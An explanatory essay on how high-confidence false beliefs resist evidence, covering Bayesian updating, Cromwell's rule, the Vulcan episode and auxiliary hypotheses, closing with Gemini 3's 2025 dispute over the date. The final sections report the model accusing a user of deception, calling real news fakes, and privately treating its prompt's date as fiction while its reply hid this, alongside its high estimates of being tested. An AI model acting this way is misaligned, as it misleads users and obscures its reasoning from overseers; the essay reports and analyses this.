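# How high-confidence false beliefs resist evidence, spread to related beliefs and lead to strange actions

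## Credence, evidence and how one belief moves another

A person, a scientific community or a computer program can be nearly certain of something false. Usually contrary evidence arrives and confidence falls. Sometimes, though, the belief persists through years of contrary evidence, related false beliefs form, and the believer starts to act in ways that look irrational to everyone else. Historians of astronomy and clinical and social psychologists have recorded such episodes. In 2025 and 2026, so did researchers working with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

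Judging whether any of these is a failure to learn requires a standard of good learning, and the usual one comes from probability theory. A *learning agent*, human or artificial, is anything that holds beliefs and revises them based on what it observes. It holds some beliefs more strongly than others. Most people are sure of their own names, fairly confident that tomorrow's train will run and doubtful about next month's weather. Bayesian epistemology, named after Thomas Bayes and his 1763 essay, measures the strength of a belief with a number from 0 to 1, called the agent's *credence* in a proposition.

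Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out two core norms for credences. They should obey the laws of probability, so an agent that is 80 per cent confident of rain should be 20 per cent confident of no rain. When new evidence comes in, the agent should *conditionalise*, which means setting to zero its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. The agent's credence before conditionalising is its *prior* and its credence afterwards is its *posterior*, so the posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. No human meets these norms exactly, partly because they require never making a logical mistake, but they let us identify the step at which a real agent went wrong, if it did.

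### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' theorem follows from the definition of conditionalising. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with the bar read as "given",

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same formula holds for not-H, with the same P(E) at the bottom. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves a version that is much easier to use:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

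The first bracket is the *prior odds*, the credence in H divided by the credence in its negation. A credence of 0.8, for example, gives odds of 4 to 1. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the observation.

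Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999999 in a false belief, which is odds of about a million to one. It makes a series of independent observations, each ten times more likely if the belief is false than if it is true. Each observation divides the odds by ten.

| Contrary observations so far | Odds in favour of the belief (rounded) | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 0.99999 |
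| 2 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 1 to 10 | 0.091 |

Suppose an agent holds a belief at odds of a million to one, and each observation it makes is ten times as likely if the belief is false. Six observations bring the agent to even odds, and after a seventh it thinks the belief is probably false. High credence alone therefore only delays correction, and the delay grows slowly. An agent that starts at a trillion to one needs only twelve of these observations to reach even odds. Correction takes longer when the evidence is weak. If each observation is only twice as likely when the belief is false, an agent that starts at a million to one needs about twenty to reach even odds, and if each is 1.1 times as likely, it needs about 145.

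The right-hand column also shows why an agent that is learning correctly can look stubborn. Over the first four observations its credence falls only from 0.999999 to 0.990, so if asked, it would say it was "practically certain" each time, even though the fourth observation changed the odds by the same factor as the sixth.

How much several pieces of evidence together support a belief depends on whether they are independent. Six thermometers that share a manufacturing fault provide something closer to one observation than to six. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the British statistician Dennis Lindley held that independence is conditional and can fail once the agent's background knowledge changes. He also warned that the way a fact is discovered affects its weight as evidence. Suppose forensic evidence shows that a criminal has some unusual trait, and the police then learn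 that a man named Smith has it. Lindley pointed out that the probability of Smith's guilt depends on whether an officer simply happened to know him or the police searched their files until they found somebody with the trait.

Improbable evidence counts against a belief only if the belief's rivals explain it better. Lindley imagined a scientist who believes that a sequence of zeros and ones is random, like the tosses of a coin. Suppose the ones fall in every odd place and the zeros in every even place, or suppose the ones fall in exactly the places whose number is prime. Randomness makes the two sequences equally unlikely, but the scientist will give up the belief far more readily over the alternating one, because a mechanism that alternates is much more plausible than one that picks out primes. The bottom half of the likelihood ratio measures how well the rivals explain the evidence. An agent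 that can think of no plausible rival may therefore see one very unlikely event after another and coherently conclude that they were coincidences.

### Certainty and Cromwell's rule

At a credence of exactly 1, the delay becomes permanent. The odds are 1 divided by 0, and no finite amount of evidence brings them down. An agent certain of H assigns zero probability to every possibility in which H is false, and conditionalising can't raise those probabilities because it rescales them by multiplication, which leaves zero at zero.

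Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence" in this way, so he proposed a further norm that he called Cromwell's rule. If a quantity can take only finitely many values, the agent should give none of them probability zero. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, puts the rule in everyday terms as keeping probabilities of 1 and 0 for what logic can prove or refute. Most people would give a probability of 0.1 to the millionth digit of pi being a 7, but someone who has calculated it correctly may go to 0 or 1 without breaking the rule.

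Lindley gives the example of a scientist who is certain that a source produces ones and zeros like a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still puts the chance of a one next at a half, and violates no law of probability. A colleague who began by allowing one chance in a million that the source produces only zeros would have sounded just as sure before the data came in. But for the colleague, each zero halves the odds on the fair coin. After twenty zeros the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after a hundred the odds against the fair coin are about 10^24 to 1.

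A model can also contain unstated certainties. Lindley went on to consider a more open-minded agent, which allows the coin any bias and estimates it from the data. If the digits strictly alternate (0, 1, 0, 1), this agent sees that half of them are ones and keeps predicting a half, because it gave no weight to the possibility that one digit might depend on the last. A model that allows for this dependence fails in turn on a repeating pattern of triplets, and each repair leaves something out. Lindley advised working with a simple model at a probability *near* one and being ready to drop it when the data look strange.

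Philosophers dispute whether the rule can hold in every case. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives probability zero to each exact value, including perfect fairness, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. For continuous quantities like this, Lindley asked only that the probability density be above zero everywhere. A more awkward problem is that plain conditionalising always breaks the rule, because it raises the credence in the evidence to 1. If an agent misreads a dial and conditionalises on the misreading, no further conditionalising can lower its credence in that misreading. The standard remedy, which Lin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Jeffrey, lets experience raise the credence in the evidence to, say, 0.95. The agent then rescales its credences so that the possibilities where the evidence is true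 sum to 0.95 and those where it is false sum to 0.05.

### What the merging theorem promises

If agents do leave room for error, a theorem proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 gives a reason to expect shared evidence to bring their beliefs together. It concerns two agents who start from different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose that whatever the first agent considers possible, the second considers possible too. Then, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents the result, the first agent gives probability one to the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinking towards zero.

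If we replace the first agent with the true process that generates the data, this becomes a result about error. With probability one, an agent whose prior does not rule out the truth will eventually forecast about as well as someone who knew the truth from the start.

The theorem has two assumptions, and both matter for false beliefs. The first is that the agents receive the same evidence, so the theorem doesn't apply to two people who read different newspapers. The second is absolute continuity, which *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes as agreement on what events are possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is essentially necessary for merging. Without it, the agents' opinions may not converge at all. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads half the time and another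 is certain that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, they can watch a million tosses together and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

QuantEcon also simulated a happier pair. One agent began by expecting heads about 11 per cent of the time and the other about 89 per cent, but neither ruled out any bias strictly between 0 and 1. The true figure was 65 per cent. After 600 tosses their predictions for the next toss differed by about one percentage point. Their opinions about the whole future were slower to meet: the largest gap over all future events had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, which is still a fair amount of disagreement after 600 shared observations. (Strictly, for a coin with one fixed bias the convergence rests on a different theorem, since both agents gave probability zero to that exact value.)

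But the theorem sets no deadline, and Lin lists among the standing worries that the long run may be too long. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) contains the objection that, on a Bayesian reading, the theorem's "probability one" concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs, so the result shows only that each agent is sure agreement is coming. Lindley's scientist with the hundred zeros is in a similar position. The scientist considered such a string very unlikely, and so can also expect, with probability one, to be well calibrated. Gordon Belot went further in 2013 and argued that convergence theorems of this kind mean that agents must be somewhat arrogant, fully confident of a talent for learning that they typically lack. Lin records the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*. An agent's confidence that it would notice its own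 mistakes is therefore poor evidence that it would.

### How a belief moves its neighbours

Beliefs rarely stand alone. Two beliefs are *correlated* when a change of credence in one changes the credence that a coherent agent gives the other, and for propositions A and B the laws of probability fix the size of the change:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A).

Let A be "the bridge upstream has collapsed" and B be "the road into town is closed". Suppose the agent thinks B is 90 per cent likely if A is true and 10 per cent likely if A is false. If its credence in A is 0.5, its credence in B is 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.5. Something then persuades the agent to raise its credence in A to 0.99. If the two conditional probabilities stay the same, its credence in B rises to 0.891 + 0.001, or 0.892, even though it has learned nothing about the road itself.

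Jeffrey's example is a gambler who knows that a horse called Mudrunner runs well on muddy courses. Seeing a black sky makes the gambler more confident of mud and, by the same formula, more confident that Mudrunner will win. Coherence requires the second change once the gambler has made the first. In the bridge example, this spread does harm only because A is false. If the bridge is standing, the right credence in the closed road is 0.1, but the agent's is 0.892, even though it reasoned correctly from one belief to the other.

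The effect weakens as it passes from one belief to the next. Suppose C depends on B in the same way that B depends on A, and depends on A only through B. The same jump in A then raises C from 0.5 to about 0.81. But a belief may be directly linked to dozens of others, and a change in it moves all of them at once.

Evidence against a derived belief also counts against the belief it came from, though not always strongly. Suppose the agent drives out and finds the road open. An open road is nine times as likely if the bridge is standing as if it has collapsed, so the odds on the collapse fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, and the credence from 0.99 to about 0.92. The agent has dropped the derived belief altogether but kept the original one almost intact. Someone who argues the agent out of a false belief's consequences one at a time may have to refute quite a few before the agent gives up the belief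 itself.

### From belief to action

The *utility* of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action will lead to that outcome. On the standard account, an agent acts rationally when it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. *Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott, 2001) described the decision theory built on this idea as the dominant model of both how people decide and how they ought to.

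By this definition, a choice can be rational even if the belief behind it is false. Suppose a walker is 99 per cent sure that the ice on a lake will hold. Crossing safely saves an hour, which is worth 1 unit, falling through is worth −50, and walking round the shore is worth 0. The expected utility of crossing is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50, or 0.49, so the walker crosses. If the ice is in fact thin, this rational choice ends in disaster. At a credence of 0.9, the expected utility is −4.1 and the walker goes round. The choice switches at a credence of about 0.98, so a difference in confidence too small to notice in conversation can decide whether the walker crosses.

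It is harder to infer a belief from an action than to predict an action from a belief. An onlooker who sees the walker step out cannot tell whether the walker is sure of the ice or thinks it might well break and does not much mind getting wet. Similarly, Lin points out that a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a bet on something they firmly believe. Strange behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a strange belief, since a motive or an earlier commitment may explain it equally well.

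An agent with a credence of 0.999999 obeys Cromwell's rule because it leaves room for error, and six observations that each favor the alternative by ten to one should bring it to about even odds. Yet many agents who would admit that they could be wrong keep their beliefs after far more contrary evidence than that. One possible reason is that Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by whatever likelihood ratio the agent supplies, and Lindley insisted that this number is as subjective as the prior. An agent can bring the ratio close to 1 by blaming a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis, a further assumption that the prediction needed. Or the agent may never run the test, because the belief itself makes the test seem not worth running. Both explanations are consistent with Bayes' rule, but the rule alone is not enough to tell which one, if either, keeps a particular agent from correcting its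 belief.

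## Newtonian gravity and the planet Vulcan

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found a planet straying from the path that Isaac Newton's theory of gravity predicted for it. Both times the French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the auxiliary hypothesis that astronomers already knew of every body large enough to affect the planet's orbit. He proposed that an unseen planet was pulling the known one off course. His first proposal led to the discovery of Neptune, but the planet he proposed the second time, Vulcan, does not exist, and astronomers spent about fifty years looking for it.

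### Two missing planets

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Forty years later Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting its position, but the planet soon drifted away from them. A few astronomers wondered whether gravity worked slightly differently so far from the Sun. Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed that Newton's law still held, and each calculated where another planet would have to be to cause the errors. Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted spot. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Gershman (2018) points out that the calculation both discovered a planet and rescued Newton's theory.

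The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was much smaller. The orbit is an ellipse, and its closest point to the Sun, the *perihelion*, gradually moves around the Sun. Newtonian astronomers could explain about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century by the pull of the other planets (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the perihelion was advancing 38 arcseconds per century faster than that, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43. At that rate, the unexplained movement alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun. Le Verrier proposed that a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was orbiting the Sun inside Mercury's orbit.

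Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor with a small observatory beside his house, soon wrote to Le Verrier that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier visited him that December, was satisfied with his account and announced the discovery on 2 January 1860. Emmanuel Liais, who had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same time with a stronger telescope, replied that he had seen nothing. In 1876 a German observer reported another spot, but photographs taken at Greenwich showed that it was an ordinary sunspot. Le Verrier calculated that Vulcan might cross the Sun on 22 March 1877, and astronomers in several countries watched for it but did not see it. He died that September, still convinced that the planet existed.

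A planet that close to the Sun would usually be lost in the glare, so the best chance of seeing it was during the few minutes of a total eclipse. At the eclipse of 29 July 1878, James Craig Watson in Wyoming and Lewis Swift in Colorado both reported unfamiliar bright objects near the Sun. Others who searched the same patch of sky found nothing, and the astronomer Christian Peters argued that Watson and Swift had mistaken two known stars for planets. Astronomers kept searching during later eclipses. Lick Observatory in California sent expeditions to photograph the sky around the Sun in 1901, 1905 and 1908, and after the third its astronomers declared the search over.

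Anyone who thought Vulcan fairly likely had good reason to travel to an eclipse to look for it, and some reason to take a round black spot on the Sun for a planet. Le Verrier had a personal interest in repeating his greatest success, the prediction of Neptune, but that success had also given everybody real evidence that unseen planets exist and that this method can find them. The motive and the evidence both favoured belief in Vulcan, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to his confidence.

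### Which belief takes the blame

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no theory predicts anything by itself. To predict where Mercury will be, an astronomer needs Newton's theory, a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, an account of how telescopes bend light, and much else. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*. If it has no solution, evidence alone can never force anyone to give up a particular belief.

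Probability theory can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each of the hypotheses behind it. Let *h* be the core belief whose resistance to evidence is in question, here Newton's theory, and let *a* be the auxiliary hypothesis that no unseen matter near the Sun affects Mercury. Together they predict that Mercury's perihelion will advance no faster than the known planets make it. The observed advance is faster, so *h* and *a* cannot both be true, but either could still be true without the other, or both could be false.

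Suppose that the agent regards h and a as independent, so that its credence in both is P(h) × P(a). Suppose also that the observation tells the agent only that they are not both true. Conditionalising sets the credence in "h and a" to zero and rescales the remaining credences, which sum to 1 − P(h)P(a). The part of the remainder in which h is true is P(h)(1 − P(a)). So

P(h | not both) = P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a)).

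Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.99 in Newton's theory and 0.60 in there being no unseen matter.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| h true, a true | 0.594 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.396 | 0.975 |
| h false, a true | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| h false, a false | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The astronomer's credence in Newton's theory falls only from 0.99 to 0.975, while their credence in a falls from 0.60 to 0.015, so they are now almost certain that something undiscovered lies near the Sun. If they had started at 0.99 in both, each would have fallen to about 0.50.

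The formula is simpler in odds form. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on h by the likelihood ratio, which here is 1 − P(a), the agent's prior doubt about the auxiliary a. An agent with 40 per cent doubt about a multiplies the odds on h by 0.4, which barely lowers its confidence in h if the odds began at 99 to 1. An agent with 1 per cent doubt multiplies them by 0.01. After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers had good reason to doubt that they knew of every planet, so a failure of the same size lowered confidence in Newton's theory less than it would have before.

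### Why it matters whether rivals do better

The formula assumes that the observation was certain to happen if h is false, which often favors the alternatives far too much. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, the philosopher Jon Dorling (1982) showed how much this assumption matters by reworking an example he first published in 1979.

The example concerns the Moon, which over the centuries had appeared to be speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace announced that Newton's theory explained the effect, and astronomers hailed a triumph. Then Adams, who had also predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The observations that had seemed to confirm the theory now contradicted it, yet astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small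 to matter. (They were right to, since the tides do slow the Earth.)

Dorling put a typical astronomer's credence at 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary. The simple formula would lower the first to 0.78. Dorling noticed, however, that nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory failed to explain the Moon's motion too. He estimated that only about a fiftieth of the credence an astronomer gave to rivals belonged to theories that would produce such an effect unaided. If we call this share *r*, his result is

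posterior odds on h = prior odds on h / (1 + r × prior odds on a).

This reduces to the simple formula when r is 1, and when r is 0 the failed prediction does not change the credence in h. When r is 1/50, the credence in Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and the credence in the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

Dorling then swapped the starting credences, so that the astronomer was less sure of Newton's theory (0.6) than of the auxiliary (0.9). Under the simple formula, the theory loses more credence than the auxiliary, falling to 0.13. But with r at 1/50, it falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. So the belief that starts out more probable doesn't always survive. Whether a rival explains the evidence better matters more, as it did with Lindley's sequences of zeros and ones.

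He thought that this was why physicists could reasonably hold on to a theory when social scientists could not. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose instead, which many other plausible theories would have predicted, so r was close to 1 and Marx's theory became much less credible.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's advance by changing Newton's law, under which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He found that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the advance. Within a decade, more precise work on the Moon's orbit had ruled this out. As long as the alternatives explained Mercury's orbit but failed elsewhere, astronomers had little reason to abandon Newton's law.

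Someone who knows how the story ended could choose numbers for this arithmetic that make the astronomers look reasonable. Dorling admitted that his figures were guesses about how scientists would have bet, but argued that the conclusion holds even if the figures change a lot. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objected more fundamentally that such reconstructions don't settle which hypothesis *ought* to be blamed. On her view, scientists solve Duhem's problem by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. The Lick expeditions fit her description well. Their photographs tested whether there was a planet near the Sun without relying on Mercury's orbit, and ruled out one way of protecting Newton's theory. But they couldn't show that the theory was wrong, because thinly spread dust might have produced the same pull without being visible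 as a planet.

### What makes a core belief robust

Michael Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued instead that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem–Quine problem has no solution. His alternative isolates the effect of learning only that h and a are not both true. It gives the simple formula above with P(a) replaced by P(a | h), the credence in the auxiliary given the core belief, so h and a no longer need to be independent. It doesn't apply when the observation also bears on h in some other way, and philosophers have disputed how often that happens.

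Gershman applied this formula from the philosophy of science to psychology. People often cling to beliefs after contrary evidence, and psychologists commonly attribute this to bias or wishful thinking. Gershman argued that a perfectly rational agent would do the same if its prior credence in the core belief were high compared with its credence in the auxiliary, and if it could replace a failed auxiliary with another that makes the surprising observation nearly certain.

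He traced this second condition to two habits of thought. One is *sparsity*, the expectation that only a few of the possible auxiliary hypotheses are at all likely. The observation rules out most of them, and nearly all the credence goes to the handful that fit. The other is *determinism*, the expectation that causes almost always produce their effects. Le Verrier's proposal had both features. He considered an unseen planet or a group of small bodies, and either one, given the right mass and orbit, would produce exactly the advance he had measured.

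The core belief is much less protected if the replacement explains the observation poorly. Suppose the astronomer with credences of 0.99 and 0.60 now thinks that Newton's theory with unseen matter gives only a one in ten chance of the observed advance, while the rivals still predict it with certainty. The astronomer's credence in Newton's theory then falls to about 0.80 instead of 0.975.

There is some evidence that people think in these ways. Gershman cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it was unreliable. In another experiment, people suggested concepts that could apply to numbers between 1 and 1,000, such as "prime numbers", and 83 per cent of their suggestions covered a fifth of the range or less. The evidence for sparsity is less consistent than the evidence for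 determinism, and at least one study found only determinism.

### Can an agent go on making excuses for ever?

If an agent may excuse each failed prediction with a new auxiliary, its core belief seems to be unfalsifiable, because an agent with enough imagination can always think of another. Karl Popper made this sort of complaint about physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. When an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that it had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide it. Popper considered the proposal unsatisfactory because it only restored agreement between theory and experiment. Philosophers call an auxiliary *ad hoc* if someone devised it specifically to accommodate an awkward result.

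Gershman replied that a Bayesian agent will consider a new auxiliary hypothesis only if that hypothesis already had an appreciable probability compared with the core belief. He calls a hypothesis "ad hoc" if it has a low prior probability but fits the data very well, and whether it is good or bad depends on both the prior and the fit. An unseen planet was a reasonable guess in 1846 because astronomers had discovered a planet within living memory.

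The simple formula also shows how repeated excuses reduce confidence in the core belief. Suppose the agent starts at odds of 99 to 1 on its core belief, and each failed prediction relied on a different auxiliary assumption to which the agent gave a credence of 0.6. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.4, so five failures bring them to about even. With a credence of 0.9 in each auxiliary, two failures would be enough.

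But this arithmetic again assumes that the rivals predicted every failure. If, for each failure, the theories that predicted it hold only a fiftieth of the rivals' share of the probability, a failure with an auxiliary at 0.6 divides the odds by 1.03, and the agent needs about 155 such failures to reach even odds. The belief is still falsifiable in principle, but the agent may not live long enough to see that many failures. And since the probabilities are the agent's own, someone who finds hidden causes plausible everywhere will pass Gershman's test with excuses that other people find absurd.

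Critics have raised the same objection to Bayesian psychology, which can seem able to explain any belief if a researcher picks suitable priors. Gershman answered that the analysis makes firm predictions about how beliefs *change*. A researcher who measures someone's priors and likelihoods can calculate the one posterior that Bayes' rule allows, then compare it with what the person actually comes to believe. Studies of this kind usually find that people use both priors and likelihoods but don't follow the rule exactly. Gershman acknowledged that nobody had yet tested his account of auxiliary hypotheses systematically, and that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings.

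### Inventing auxiliaries in the laboratory

People readily invent auxiliary hypotheses. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated and extended an old study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a psychologist's sketch of a student called Tom W., describing him as orderly, rather dull and without much sympathy for other people. They were warned that the sketch was based on tests of uncertain validity. They ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each. They then learned that he was training to teach disabled children, and had to explain how this fitted with the sketch.

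Only 8 per cent said that the sketch might be wrong, despite the warning. About 75 per cent supplied a new fact or connection, for example that Tom had had a difficult childhood and wanted to help others. The same 119 people also read two other stories. They invented auxiliaries in 47 per cent of their answers to the one about a social situation and 35 per cent of their answers to the one about a physical event. Across all three stories, 52 per cent of answers contained an auxiliary and 37 per cent questioned the original report.

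In a second experiment, 29 people read pairs of conflicting reports whose sources differed in credibility, so they could easily have dismissed the less credible one. They still invented an auxiliary hypothesis in 27 per cent of cases. They did so most often, in 38 per cent of cases, when a credible report contradicted a doubtful one, but with so few participants the analysis found no reliable effect of credibility.

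These results show that people explain evidence away even when they don't cherish the belief it contradicts, since the participants had known of Tom W. for only a few minutes. The results don't show that this is irrational, because a cold man can train as a teacher. The sketch and the outcome may both be true, and the best explanation may be one that reconciles them. The researchers also didn't measure how probable participants had thought each auxiliary was beforehand, so the results can't test the formula.

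A 2018 experiment by Gershman, Dorfman and other colleagues comes closer, because it controlled what the participants believed. Participants chose repeatedly between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. Some were told that a generous tycoon occasionally replaced a mine's contents with gold, so gold might be poor evidence about the mine but rocks were informative. Others were told that a bandit occasionally replaced the contents with rocks. Participants learned more from rocks when they had been told about the tycoon than when they had been told about the bandit. They generally learned more from good outcomes, but their beliefs about interference shifted this tendency in the direction that the Bayesian analysis predicts.

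### Conspiracy theories

*Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) applies Strevens's formula to belief in conspiracies, such as the belief that Princess Diana is still alive. Photographs of her funeral count against this belief only when combined with the auxiliary hypothesis that the media report such events reliably. Someone who begins with a credence of 0.99 that she is alive and 0.60 that the media are reliable is in the same position as the astronomer in the table. After seeing the photographs, this person is still 97.5 per cent sure that Diana is alive, and is now almost certain that the media are unreliable.

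That second change can do more damage than the first belief did. An agent that has stopped trusting the media has also lost a reason to doubt many other conspiracy theories. Surveys find that people who believe one such theory tend to believe others, even about unrelated events, and Poth and Dolega suggest that a shared belief in official deceit can produce this pattern. (Distrust of the source is a special kind of auxiliary because it can excuse almost any evidence that the source supplies.)

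Gershman pointed out that the excuses also tend to multiply. People who deny the Holocaust must explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they claim the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration records don't show it. If they then claim the records are false, they have to explain who falsified them and why. Each added claim makes the story less probable, unless the believer already finds deception on that scale likely.

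People who suspect a conspiracy are sometimes right. After the 1972 burglary at the Watergate building in Washington, President Nixon's administration denied any involvement. People who suspected a conspiracy had to assume a cover-up, and Nixon's own tape recordings later confirmed it. Poth and Dolega compare this to Neptune, which Strevens called a "glorious rescue", because in both cases the new auxiliary led to predictions that turned out to be true. They conclude that rejecting an auxiliary to save a core belief is not irrational in itself, but that it is irrational never to settle, over the long run, on beliefs that the evidence supports well. By that standard, the astronomers who searched for Vulcan did better than most conspiracy theorists, because they eventually gave up the idea.

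### What ended the search

They gave it up for good because of a new theory. On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein presented a calculation of Mercury's orbit from his general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. In the theory's modern notation, the perihelion of a planet advances on each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c² × A × (1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, A half the length of the orbit's long axis and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

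Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years when they learned in 1915 that a rival theory predicted it. Dorling's version of the formula shows why that made such a difference. Suppose an astronomer still had a credence of 0.99 in Newton's theory before taking Mercury into account, and that the failed searches had raised the credence in there being no unseen matter to 0.95. With r at 1/50, Mercury's advance lowers the credence in Newton's theory only to 0.986, even though unseen matter is now an unlikely explanation. If general relativity then takes up nearly all of the credence given to Newton's rivals, r rises to almost 1, and the credence in Newton's theory falls to about 0.83.

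The precision of Einstein's result further lowers the credence in Newton's theory. Unseen matter could have produced almost any advance, depending on its amount and location. If we assume it had a one in twenty chance of producing the observed 43 arcseconds, while general relativity predicts that figure exactly, that credence falls to about 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a belief can withstand an anomaly for half a century and then collapse without any new measurement of the anomaly.

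Einstein's supporters soon needed an auxiliary hypothesis of their own. At the solar eclipse of 1919, British astronomers at Sobral in Brazil photographed stars near the Sun with two telescopes to see how far its gravity bent their light. One telescope gave the value Einstein had predicted, but the other, which was slightly larger, gave a result closer to Newton's. The astronomers rejected the second result because they thought the Sun's heat had probably distorted that telescope's mirror, though they had no direct evidence of this at the time. Dorling still defends them, because such a distortion would have made bending of the size Einstein predicted look closer to Newton's value, and nobody could think of a plausible fault in the other telescope that would have had the opposite effect.

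## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 Google's newest model, Gemini 3, concluded that a user was lying to it about what year it was. In a conversation, the user is often a language model's only source of news about the present, so the model has nothing to check the user's claims against. The British astronomers of 1919, by contrast, could reject the plates from one telescope because they had a second telescope to compare it with.

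### An argument about the date

Language models learn from text that stops at some date, and their developers release them months later. Gemini 3's text stopped in 2024. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, but Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access a day early. According to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana reposted, he told the model that it was 17 November 2025, and the model accused him of trying to trick it.

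Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and Google search results. The model called them AI-generated fakes and listed their "dead giveaways", including tiny details in the search-result thumbnails. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were forgeries too. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines, wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him. Karpathy had already given it those headlines, which included the delay of a video game and Warren Buffett's last big investment before retiring, but the model accepted them only after finding them through the search tool.

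Karpathy suspected that he had been using an earlier version with an out-of-date *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. If that prompt gave a date in 2024, what he told the model conflicted with the developer's instructions as well as with its training. Other people recognised the behaviour, though. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions users who had argued with language models over plain facts, such as who held political office.

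### Real news treated as fiction

After the release, users found similar doubts in conversations where the system prompt gave the right date or the search tool was working. Google shows users a lightly summarised version of Gemini's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as being in the future and OpenAI's GPT-5 as an imaginary product, and it planned to edit the newsletter as fiction. Its reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no sign of this reasoning.

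Blair also reported that Gemini 3 often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99 per cent. During a casual coding task, it gave her figures between 10 and 65 per cent for the chance that it was being tested.

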